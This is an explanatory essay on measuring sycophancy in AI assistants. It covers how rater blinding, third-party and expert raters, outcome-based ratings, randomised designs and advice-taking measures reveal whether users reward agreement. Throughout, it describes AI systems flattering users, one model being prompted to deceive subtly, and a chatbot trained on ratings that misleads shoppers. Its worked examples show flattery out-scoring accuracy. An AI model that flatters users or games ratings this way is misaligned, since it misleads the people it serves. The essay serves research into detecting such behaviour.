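When the user's opinion is left out of the prompt, users who rate the response still know what they think and may still reward agreement. But their agreement is better evidence of reliability, because the assistant answered without being told their opinion. Such prompts are less realistic, since people do tell assistants what they think, and a model that always defers to the user's opinion would score as well on them as one that never does. The wording of a question can also reveal an opinion, as when someone asks how many antibiotics to take for a cold. When someone asks about a quarrel, their account is already one-sided, so removing their opinion would leave little to answer.

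Removing the user's opinion only from the rater's copy preserves the reply that the user received. However, a reply that begins "You're right" still reveals the opinion, and editing those words out changes the reply. The rater also needs to see the user's claim to judge whether it called for correction. If a user plans to take antibiotics and the assistant explains how many tablets to take, the reply may look competent to a rater who doesn't know what the tablets are for.

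### A rater with no stake

Having a third party rate the response removes the pleasure of being supported and the annoyance of being contradicted, because the rater didn't make the claim. But the rater may share the user's belief. Someone who also thinks that antibiotics cure colds will see the correction as a mistake.

Suppose an assistant endorses a user's belief, and raters who share that belief score the assistant one point too high, while raters who hold the opposite belief score it one point too low. The average score from third parties will be 0.4 points too high if 70% of them share the belief, and 0.4 points too low if 30% do. People rating replies to their own claims all share the belief, so their average will be one point too high. Third parties reduce the error, but in this example they eliminate it only if the two groups are the same size.

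Sharma and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, with models now long out of date. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people typically use ten percent of their brains, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, assigned to each being true. For every misconception, a model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it. To make the defence convincing, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. A preference model predicts which response people will prefer, and developers use it to train assistants.

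Five crowdworkers compared each pair of paragraphs, giving 1,330 comparisons. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they were told not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the truthful paragraph, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic paragraph above the full correction 45% of the time. When the correction was only "I don't think that's right" or similar, it scored the sycophantic paragraph higher for 95% of misconceptions across all difficulty levels.

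The crowdworkers had no stake in the claims, so wounded pride cannot explain their mistakes. They may already have believed the misconception, or the false argument may have persuaded them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The difficulty scale is also rough, because Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so only the top one or two levels can contain many claims that it rated as more likely than that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true, in which case the crowdworkers who chose the "sycophantic" paragraph were right.

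The researchers also combined the five crowdworkers' choices by majority vote, which helps only when most raters tend to be right. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of preferring the false paragraph, a majority of five will prefer it 32% of the time, but this rises to 68% if each rater's chance is 60%.

In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 existing comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Later work suggests that this preference is modest and varies with how researchers collect the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, where crowdworkers rated responses as if they had written the requests,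 and 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the raters may not be the only cause of these differences.

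An evaluator should be careful about asking third-party raters to play the user, because this could bring the agreement effect back. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies higher even when they only imagined being the person in a dispute. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), annotators rated other people's conversations as if they were the users, so their ratings could show the same effect.

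People asked to act as evaluators are still not third parties if they rate replies to their own prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a leaderboard built on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations, ranked GPT-5 surprisingly low. Scale AI then had annotators write prompts specifically to test the model, and GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with 11 of 12 rivals. These annotators had a different purpose from ordinary users, but they too were rating replies to their own prompts.

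### Experts and reference answers

A reference answer directly addresses misconceptions that raters share with users. A rater who has a note explaining that antibiotics don't work on cold viruses needs to rely less on their own belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their AI grader reference information about whether each claim is valid. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 responses, and the agreed verdict of five experts on 92.9% of another 99.

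Experts can have biases about sources too, so evaluators often combine the two kinds of blinding. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four replies to the same request for advice, shown in random order with their sources hidden. For one ranking, they imagined the person following the advice consistently over the next few months. This directs attention to the advice's effects rather than how pleasant it is to read, though the experts still have to guess those effects.

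In Naveed and Fain's writing study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions of the model and revised their drafts. Another AI model scored every draft from 0 to 5 using the rubric of an English-language test. It was not shown which version had given the feedback or whether the draft was the first or the last. Average gains ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The lower trust ratings for the accuracy-first version came from the separate study of policy discussions, so these results do not show that the people who trusted that version less were helped equally well by it. The emails may also have been too easy to reveal a difference.

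Experts are expensive, reference answers can be wrong, and many questions have no reference answer. Even when there is one, a rater may favour the warmer of two correct replies. An expert's score also cannot show whether users find the assistant trustworthy, so the evaluator still needs users' ratings. Comparing those ratings with experts' scores can show where users trust an assistant more or less than it deserves.

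### Ratings given after the outcome

Users can become better judges of advice once they see how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on a prediction, which the assistant can influence by making the user too optimistic. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

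hindsight value = expected benefit, given a forecast that the conversation did not influence

Hindsight simulation uses an AI model to simulate what happens when the user acts on the advice, and shows the rater this outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant cannot improve its rating by making the user expect too much.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for products whose features they could not see. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after simulated outcomes. An AI model played the customer when training both. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it, and everyone rated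 the chatbot again.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

Actual benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, although one left customers much worse off. Ratings given after the outcome differed by 1.06 points.

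The worse chatbot misled people about products and did not have to agree with their opinions, so this is only indirect evidence about agreement. The outcomes were also unusually clear, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not. By contrast, most colds clear up within a week or two whatever the user takes, so a user who took the antibiotics would recover and might then rate the assistant that endorsed them even higher.

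Luck also makes outcomes less informative about the quality of the advice. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50%, and users give 6 points after a good outcome and 3 after a bad one. Good advice will then average 5.1 points and bad advice 4.5, a gap of only 0.6.

Users also have to recognise a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. But it was still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. These are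 correlations among conversations that users chose to rate, so they do not show how the same users would have rated better advice. Waiting for outcomes before collecting ratings may also miss users who regret following the advice and never return.

### What only the user knows

Blinding can discard information that only the user has. One of Surge AI's evaluators criticised GPT-4o for treating their question as highly sensitive when they had wanted practical advice. Another marked GPT-5 down for answering with a bulleted list of solutions when they had wanted a sensitive conversation. A third party could easily have misjudged what either evaluator wanted. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people's authentic values seldom appear directly in a transcript, so a third party could misjudge those too.

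An evaluator can give third-party raters some information about the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read descriptions of users and judged which of two responses to a coding request served each user better, for example in tone or in how well it fit their way of working. They were told not to judge correctness. This method works for needs that someone can write down in advance. But if the description includes the user's opinion on the question, annotators may favour the response that agrees with it.

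The objection does not hold for factual claims. Whether antibiotics kill viruses does not depend on who is asking. A user may be allergic to penicillin, which matters for the advice, but they can mention this without giving an opinion on antibiotics and colds.

The objection partly holds for quarrels. The user knows what both people said and what happened between them before, but sees it from one side. A third party who has only the user's account doesn't share the user's personal stake in the verdict, but still depends on what the user chose to include.

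The objection is strongest when the question is about the user's own preferences or experience. Only the user can report whether an explanation made sense to them or a correction felt condescending, and they are usually the best judge of whether a plan fits their work schedule. The objection is also strong for trust, because only the user can report how willing they are to depend on an assistant.

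Raters who can't see the user's opinion can check the facts, while users judge whether the advice suits them. Users may still give higher ratings when the assistant agrees with them, because an evaluator can't hide their own opinions from them. But the evaluator can randomize whether the response agrees with the user.

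## Changing only whether the response agrees

To find out how much agreement adds to a rating, an evaluator would ideally get two ratings from the same user, one of a response that agrees with them and one of a response that disagrees but is otherwise just as good. The agreement effect is the difference between the two:

agreement effect = rating if the response agrees − rating if it disagrees

Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because a user can give only one of them under the same conditions. Once the user with the cold has read that antibiotics will help, they can't rate the correction as if they had never seen the endorsement. An evaluator can still estimate the average effect by randomly choosing which response each user sees. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in knowledge, mood and generosity, and in traits that nobody measured. The difference between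 the groups' average ratings is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect of seeing one response instead of the other, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018).

Randomisation makes the users comparable, but not the responses. If the agreeing response is also kinder or less accurate, the gap in trust partly reflects its tone or accuracy. An evaluator can address this by giving one response to users with opposite views, by matching responses that reach opposite conclusions, or by varying agreement, correctness and tone separately.

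### One response, readers with opposite views

If supporters of a policy rate a response higher than opponents do, the difference must come from the readers, because the response's wording and accuracy are the same for both groups.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used this approach in 2025 to study political slant. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, but Republicans saw a stronger slant.

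The researchers also asked about quality. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher marks than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave much higher marks to answers rated as unslanted. On these questions, people seem to prefer an answer that takes no side to one that takes theirs. Similarly, Song and colleagues' participants trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the agreeing one.

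However, slant is also a rating here, so someone who dislikes an answer for any reason may call it both slanted and poor, which would make unslanted answers look better than they are. The evidence is stronger where the researchers changed the answers. When they told models to be neutral, users found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. A user's party is also only a rough guide to whether they agree with an answer, since some Republicans oppose the death penalty.

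Researchers can't randomly assign users' opinions, so people with opposite views may also differ in how they use the rating scale. Adding a second response that argues the opposite side solves much of this problem. In this invented example, people rate two responses about whether schools should require uniforms.

| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Response in favour of uniforms | 5.5 | 3.5 |
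| Response against uniforms | 4.0 | 4.6 |

An evaluator who used only the response in favour would estimate the agreement effect at 2.0 points. With both responses, ratings average 5.05 from people who agreed and 3.75 from people who disagreed, so the effect is 1.3 points. Each average includes each group once and each response once, so a generous group or a better-written response cannot produce the gap. In this example, supporters are the more generous group, rating 0.7 points higher overall than opponents. Kahan and colleagues' experiment with the climate scientist had the same structure, with two excerpts and readers on both sides.

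### Matched responses with opposite conclusions

Changing a response's conclusion usually means changing its arguments, and one set of arguments may be better than the other. Research on how scientists judge each other's work suggests a way to avoid this problem, because a study's methods can stay the same when its results change.

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for their work. The manuscript described an invented experiment testing the claim by critics of behaviourism that rewards reduce children's interest in an activity once the rewards stop. All the referees read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the results favoured rewards. In another, he swapped two sets of data and the labels on their curves, so the results went against rewards. For a third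 group, he left the results out and said they were still in preparation.

The referees rated the manuscript from 0 to 6.

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

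The referees rated the methodology 1.8 points lower when the results were unwelcome, although the methods were word for word the same. They thought the topic equally relevant whatever the results, so they were not marking down everything about the unwelcome version.

The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not planned. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the referees who read the unwelcome results, 71.4% pointed this out, compared with 25% of those who read the welcome ones. A user might similarly find a real fault in a correction and overlook the same fault in an endorsement. The comparison between the two assistants would then be unfair, even though each criticism was fair.

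The group without results provides a neutral comparison. Its ratings for scientific contribution and publication were about as high as those for the welcome version and significantly higher than those for the unwelcome one. Unwelcome results therefore seem to have lowered these ratings more than welcome results raised them. This is uncertain, because referees still waiting for the results may have expected ones they would like.

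Only 67 referees replied, which left about a dozen in each group, and the gap in methodology ratings is barely statistically significant. Referees who read the same version also hardly agreed. They had predicted an agreement of .69 on methodology, where 1 is perfect, but the actual figure was .03. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them.

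A larger trial found the same pattern with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises the trial, in which two versions of a manuscript differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower. But they may have preferred positive findings in general, so the trial does not show that they favoured findings they agreed with.

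Jonathan Koehler's 1993 study of judgments about telepathy research avoids this ambiguity because it included both sides of a dispute. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, describes how he sent reports of an invented experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics. The reports had either good or bad methods and either positive or negative results. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics returned ratings, and both groups gave higher ratings to reports whose results matched their beliefs. A general preference for positive results cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised ratings of the same reports in both groups. The effect was somewhat stronger among skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < .10).

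Political experiments suggest how large such effects tend to be. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined experiments on whether people judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their politics. The average correlation was .245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups. Liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255) barely differed.

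The raters may still have been reasonable. A skeptic with good grounds to doubt telepathy also has grounds to suspect an experiment that finds it, just as a confident user has grounds to doubt an adviser who contradicts them. *Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments, with 4,010 participants, designed to separate what people expected a study to find from what they hoped it would find. Some participants rated the study's quality before learning its result, which gave an impartial benchmark. Among the others, expectations and hopes each independently biased the ratings. So the agreement effect probably includes both an inference from existing beliefs and a reaction to good or bad news.

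### Varying agreement and correctness together

Telepathy reports could have good or bad methods as well as welcome or unwelcome results. An evaluator could likewise vary whether an assistant's response is correct or wrong, agrees or disagrees with the user, and is warm or plain, which makes eight kinds of response. Sun and Wang varied agreement and praise independently, which is part of this design. Naveed and Fain changed agreement, tone and accuracy together, so they could not separate the effects of each.

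Leaving tone aside, suppose that users give these average ratings on a 7-point scale.

| | Response agrees with the user | Response disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Response is wrong | 5.4 | 3.8 |

These users do give correct responses higher scores than wrong ones, by 0.6 points when the response agrees with them and 1.0 point when it disagrees. But agreement raises scores more, by 1.2 points for correct responses and 1.6 for wrong ones.

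Now suppose that users are right about 70% of the questions they ask. An assistant that always gives the correct answer will agree with them 70% of the time and correct them the other 30%, while an assistant that always agrees will be correct 70% of the time:

always correct: 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 4.8 = 5.64

always agrees: 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 5.4 = 5.82

The less accurate assistant gets the higher average rating, even though it makes a mistake on 30% of questions and the other makes none. The two give identical responses whenever the user is right, so their ratings differ only on questions the user gets wrong. On those questions, users give 5.4 for being told they are right and 4.8 for being corrected. The flatterer's average lead is therefore 0.6 points multiplied by the user's error rate. It would be 0.06 points if users were right 90% of the time, and zero only if they were always right.

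An honest but imperfect assistant that answers independently and is right 80% of the time would score even lower, averaging 5.37. Its average would rise by 0.27 points if it became perfectly accurate, but by 0.45 if it agreed with everyone instead.

### Why the four averages come from different users

The table's gaps between agreeing and disagreeing responses, 1.2 points for correct responses and 1.6 for wrong ones, don't isolate the effect of agreement. On a yes-or-no claim, a correct response agrees with users who are right and disagrees with users who are wrong. The 1.2-point gap therefore compares two kinds of user, or the same users on questions they find easy and questions they find hard.

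The user with the cold believes something false, so no response can both be correct and agree with them. Rearranging the four averages by user shows which comparisons are possible.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 6.0 (agrees) | 3.8 (disagrees) |
| User is wrong | 4.8 (disagrees) | 5.4 (agrees) |

An evaluator can randomly assign the correct or the wrong response within each row, but this always changes agreement at the same time. Users who are right give the correct response 2.2 points more. For them, agreement and correctness both favour the same response, so 2.2 is the sum of the two effects. Users who are wrong give the wrong response 0.6 points more, which is the agreement effect minus any credit they give for correctness:

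agreement effect + correctness effect = 2.2 (users who are right)

agreement effect − correctness effect = 0.6 (users who are wrong)

If the effects are the same for all users, agreement adds 1.4 points and correctness adds 0.8. But they probably differ. People who hold a false belief may be unable to tell that a correction is right, so they may give it no credit. For them, agreement would then add only 0.6 points. If agreement also adds 0.6 points for users who are right, correctness adds 1.6 for them. Both explanations fit all four averages exactly, although the agreement effect is more than twice as large in the first, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not show which is right.

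This is an identification problem, meaning that the data cannot determine the quantity of interest without a further assumption. It also affects the experiments on quarrels. The forum had judged everyone in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes to be in the wrong, as in the bottom row. The approving reply's 0.64-point lead in quality is therefore the agreement effect minus any credit participants gave the other reply for its better verdict. If they gave half a point of credit, for example, the agreement effect was 1.14 points.

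### What a better design can repair

Randomisation ensures that users who get the agreeing response are similar to users who get the other one. It cannot remove the logical link between agreement and correctness, because a response that agrees with a user's claim is correct only if the claim is correct.

Questions with more than two possible answers can partly separate agreement from correctness. Suppose a user believes that bacteria cause colds. One assistant says bacteria, another says a fungus and a third says a virus, and the user rates them 5.4, 4.2 and 4.8. The first two are both wrong, so the 1.2-point gap between them is the effect of agreement with correctness held fixed. The last two both contradict the user, so the 0.6-point gap between them is the effect of being correct. The wrong answers should be about equally plausible to people with no opinion, or the 1.2-point gap will also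 reflect a difference in plausibility. This method does not work for a user who already knows that viruses cause colds, because a response to that user is correct exactly when it agrees with them.

The evaluator could also use questions of value, where neither side is correct and only the quality of the arguments has to match. The results may not carry over to factual questions, since people might resent disagreement about school uniforms more than disagreement about chemistry. Another option is to follow Mahoney and have the assistant report an invented trial, with results that support the user's view in one version and contradict it in the other. The methods would be equally good in both versions, and users could not already know the result because the trial never took place. The evaluator would have to tell them afterwards that it was fictional, particularly if it was about medicine.

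A neutral condition shows whether users reward agreement or punish disagreement, but it does not separate agreement from correctness. A neutral response to a settled factual question would be misleading, so the evaluator could instead have users rate the assistant's evidence before they see its conclusion, as participants did in the experiments on preferences and expectations. This works only if the evidence does not reveal the conclusion. A summary of how a trial recruited its patients might be suitable, but an explanation of what antibiotics do to bacteria would not be.

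Matched items control for differences between questions. If 70% of users get a question right, the evaluator can compare the ratings of users who got it right with those of users who got it wrong, so difficulty cannot explain any gap. Having each user rate responses to many questions, some of which they get right and some wrong, controls for some users rating more generously than others. With enough users and questions, an evaluator can use both controls at once. Even then, users may not see the merit of the correct answer to a question they got wrong.

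### Telling good answers from bad, and being lenient

Agreement might make users worse at telling good responses from bad ones, or it might make them more willing to trust all responses. A difference in average ratings does not show which. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two effects.

Suppose users say whether or not they trust each response. The hit rate is the share of correct responses they trust, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong responses they trust. The theory combines these into two measures:

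sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Zero sensitivity means users trust wrong responses as often as correct ones. Negative bias means they tend to trust responses, and positive bias means they tend to distrust them. The table gives invented results for responses that agree with the user and responses that disagree.

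| | Correct responses trusted | Wrong responses trusted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response agrees | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Response disagrees | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

These users distinguish correct responses from wrong ones about equally well whether or not the response agrees with them, but they apply a much lower standard to responses that agree. Sensitivity is almost the same in both rows, and nearly all of the difference is in bias. The gap between correct and wrong responses is 30 percentage points when the response disagrees with the user and 20 when it agrees, but percentages get squeezed together near 100%, and z adjusts for this.

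On a 7-point scale, an evaluator could count ratings of 5 or more as trust, then repeat the calculation with other cut-offs. Comparing the results helps to check the formulas' assumption that users' impressions of correct and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width.

The evaluator has to calculate the measures separately for responses that agree and disagree with the user. A user might trust every response that agrees with them and no others, and be right 70% of the time. If the assistant answers yes-or-no questions independently of the user, they will trust 70% of its correct responses and 30% of its wrong ones. Their overall sensitivity would be 1.05 and their bias exactly zero, which makes them look like a fairly good and impartial judge. Yet among the responses that agree with them, they trust the wrong ones just as much as the correct ones, so all of their apparent skill comes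 from what they already knew.

Even separate measures still have the identification problem. On yes-or-no claims, users who are right rate the correct responses that agree, and users who are wrong rate the wrong responses that agree. A difference in sensitivity could therefore reflect who was rating. Questions with several answers also help with this, but mainly for users who are wrong.

### Why adjusting for perceived agreement can make things worse

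An easier approach would be to ask users after the conversation whether the assistant agreed with them, and then compare only users who gave the same answer. Many evaluators would do this by adding perceived agreement as a control variable in a regression. This can bias the results of a well-designed experiment, because the response affects whether users report agreement.

Montgomery and colleagues explain the problem with an imagined trial of a civics class meant to increase voting. Researchers randomly assign students to the class, measure their interest in politics afterwards and compare voting rates only among students with low interest. If the class works, it will have raised the interest of students who were open to politics. Those who took it and still have low interest are therefore mostly the students least likely to vote under any circumstances, who tend to come from poorer families.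 The low-interest students who did not take the class are a more mixed group and may vote more often, which would make a useful class look harmful.

The same thing can happen with trust ratings. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 400 users to an agreeing or a disagreeing response, and half of the users in each group are generous raters and half are strict. Generous users give the disagreeing response 5 points and strict users give it 3. Agreement raises every user's rating by 1 point. After the agreeing response, all the generous users and half of the strict ones say the assistant agreed with them. After the disagreeing response, half of the generous users say so, perhaps because they remember its polite opening, and none of the strict ones do.

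| User's report | Average rating after agreeing response | Average rating after disagreeing response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It agreed with me" | 5.33 (100 generous, 50 strict) | 5.00 (50 generous) | 0.33 |
| "It did not agree with me" | 4.00 (50 strict) | 3.67 (50 generous, 100 strict) | 0.33 |
| All users | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The simple comparison of all users gives the correct answer, 1 point. Adjusting for perceived agreement reduces it to a third of a point, because the two groups being compared no longer have equal numbers of generous users. If generous users gave the disagreeing response 6 points and strict users gave it 2, the adjusted difference would be −0.33, and the evaluator would conclude that agreement lowers trust.

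Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can be in either direction and of any size, and that a larger sample does not remove it. Adjusting for the variable the treatment affected does not help either, because the imbalance is in another variable, here generosity, which the evaluator may not have measured.

The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles on experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 of them (46.7%) adjusted for something measured after the treatment or dropped participants because of it. In nine articles, the authors' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected that variable. An evaluator who excluded users for failing to notice that the assistant agreed with them would make the same mistake.

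Asking users whether the assistant agreed is still useful, as long as the evaluator keeps every user in the main comparison, whatever their answer. The average answers show whether the two versions came across as intended.

The user's own opinion is different, because the evaluator needs it to decide whether a response agrees. Asking for it before the conversation may affect how the user responds. A user who has just ticked "antibiotics cure colds" may feel more committed to that view, and so react more strongly to a correction. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, analyse the trade-off between asking before and asking afterwards. Their example is an experiment in Kenya on whether campaign speeches about land appeal more to people who feel insecure about their own land. Asking about land first might make everyone think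 about it, while asking afterwards might pick up worries that the speech had caused.

The researchers in Kenya chose at random whether to ask each person before or after the speech. Blackwell and colleagues show that even this design cannot give a definite answer without further assumptions, although reasonable ones narrow the range of possible answers. In practice, asking first may have little effect. Blackwell and colleagues cite one comparison of several experiments that found similar results whether researchers asked just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. An evaluator could therefore record users' opinions a week or so in advance, mixed in with questions on other subjects.

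Asking users for their view after they have read the response is particularly risky with an AI assistant. If a correction has already changed a user's mind, the evaluator would count it as a response that agreed with them, and the trust it earned by persuading them would look like evidence that people trust assistants that agree.

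## Measuring trust by what people do with advice

An evaluator can show users an assistant's advice and record what they do with it, rather than asking how far they trust the assistant. If the evaluator pays users for accurate answers, following bad advice costs them money, whereas saying they trust the assistant risks nothing. This brings the measure closer to the definition of trust as a willingness to depend on the assistant when a mistake has consequences.

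Most experiments of this kind use the judge-adviser system, in which a person, called the judge, gives an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. In one experiment in Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), students guessed the year the Suez Canal opened. Later, a computer showed them their own guess again, say 1905, and another student's, say 1830, and they gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, and they never saw the right answers.

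The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 120, the judge has moved 20 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is one third. A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, one who moves halfway to it gives it 0.5, and one who adopts it gives it 1.

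### How far people discount advice

Averaging the two estimates is a good rule when judge and adviser are about equally accurate and make independent errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. People usually move less than halfway toward the advice, a tendency Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Yaniv's 30 students gave other students' estimates an average weight of 0.27, although those estimates were slightly more accurate than their own. Even this limited use of advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45.

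A later meta-analysis of 129 data sets, with 17,296 participants, found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the experimenter described the adviser as good, for instance as an expert, and 0.37 when the description was neutral. The true averages may be a little lower, because the analysis found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published.

An average weight can also hide how individual users responded. If one user in three adopts the advice outright and the other two ignore it, the average is one third, though nobody moved a third of the way. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the individual weights were about 0.3 or lower, 22% were about 0.7 or higher, and 20% were in between.

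Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. An AI assistant that explains its answer should reduce this imbalance. Discounting may also be a sensible habit. Jaquiery argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that participants in these experiments also live in a world where being too trusting can end very badly.

People also tend to give less weight to advice that is further from their own view. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the computer chose advice that was near the student's first estimate, far from it or in between. The table shows the results for the more knowledgeable half of the students. The last column is the weight times the distance, which is roughly how far they moved their estimates.

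| Advice | Average distance from first estimate | Weight of advice | Approximate movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 24 years | 0.33 | 8 years |
| Intermediate | 50 years | 0.27 | 14 years |
| Far | 94 years | 0.17 | 16 years |

The less knowledgeable half showed no clear pattern. *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is...* (Ravazzolo and Røisland, 2010) shows that the distance effect can be rational when people are unsure how competent the adviser is. An estimate far from their own then suggests the adviser may be poor, for the same reason that agreement is evidence of reliability.

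Because of the distance effect, weight of advice can be higher for an assistant that shifts its answers towards the user's. Suppose the right answer is 160 and the user's first estimate is 100. An honest assistant says 160, the user gives this advice a weight of 0.2, and their final estimate is 112. A sycophantic assistant says 120, the user gives this advice a weight of 0.4, and their final estimate is 108. The sycophantic assistant's weight of advice is twice as high, but its user ends up further from the right answer.

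### When the advice matches the first estimate

Weight of advice is undefined when the adviser fully agrees with the first estimate, such as when both are 100, because the formula divides by zero. It therefore cannot be used to score the responses that matter most for measuring sycophancy.

The evaluator has no good way to score answers that match the user's own estimate, because the data don't support one method over another. Suppose an assistant matches the user's estimate on half of the questions and gets an average weight of 0.4 on the rest. If the evaluator drops the matching answers, the assistant scores 0.4, the same as one that never matched the user and had an average weight of 0.4. Counting each match as 0, because the user did not move, lowers the score to 0.2. Counting each match as 1, because the user's final answer equals the advice, raises it to 0.7.

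Near agreement causes a similar problem. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students to estimate the distances between pairs of European capitals. The program raised or lowered each student's estimate by 5% to 75% and presented the result as advice from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 in an earlier experiment. Students kept their estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it. As the gap between advice and estimate grew, the weight of advice rose steeply and then slowly declined. Yaniv's earlier work could not show the low weights for very near advice because it grouped these gaps into three broad categories.

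Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their own estimate, so they had not simply ignored the near advice. Confidence no longer rose once the advice differed from their estimate by more than about 35 to 40%. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, had the same pattern. A weight of zero can therefore mean either that the judge dismissed the advice or that they took it as confirmation of their own estimate.

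### Measures that can score an agreeing adviser

The change in confidence is the most direct substitute, and on a yes-or-no question it can be put on the same footing as accuracy. Suppose a user thinks they are 70% likely to be right, the assistant agrees, and they then think they are 80% likely to be right. If they treat the assistant as independent and follow the rules of probability, then

odds of being right after agreement ÷ odds before = b ÷ (1 − b)

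where *b* is the accuracy they credit the assistant with. The user's odds rose from 70:30 to 80:20, a factor of 1.71, so they are treating the assistant as 63% accurate.

The same calculation works in reverse when the assistant disagrees. If a user treats it as 63% accurate, their confidence should fall from 70% to about 58%. If it falls only to 65%, they are treating the assistant as 56% accurate when it contradicts them and 63% accurate when it agrees. This gap is a behavioural counterpart of the agreement effect. A user who suspected the assistant of flattery should show the opposite pattern, gaining little confidence when it agrees and losing a lot when it disagrees. However, the method requires users to report their confidence as a probability, which people often do badly, and it relies on what they say rather than on what they do.

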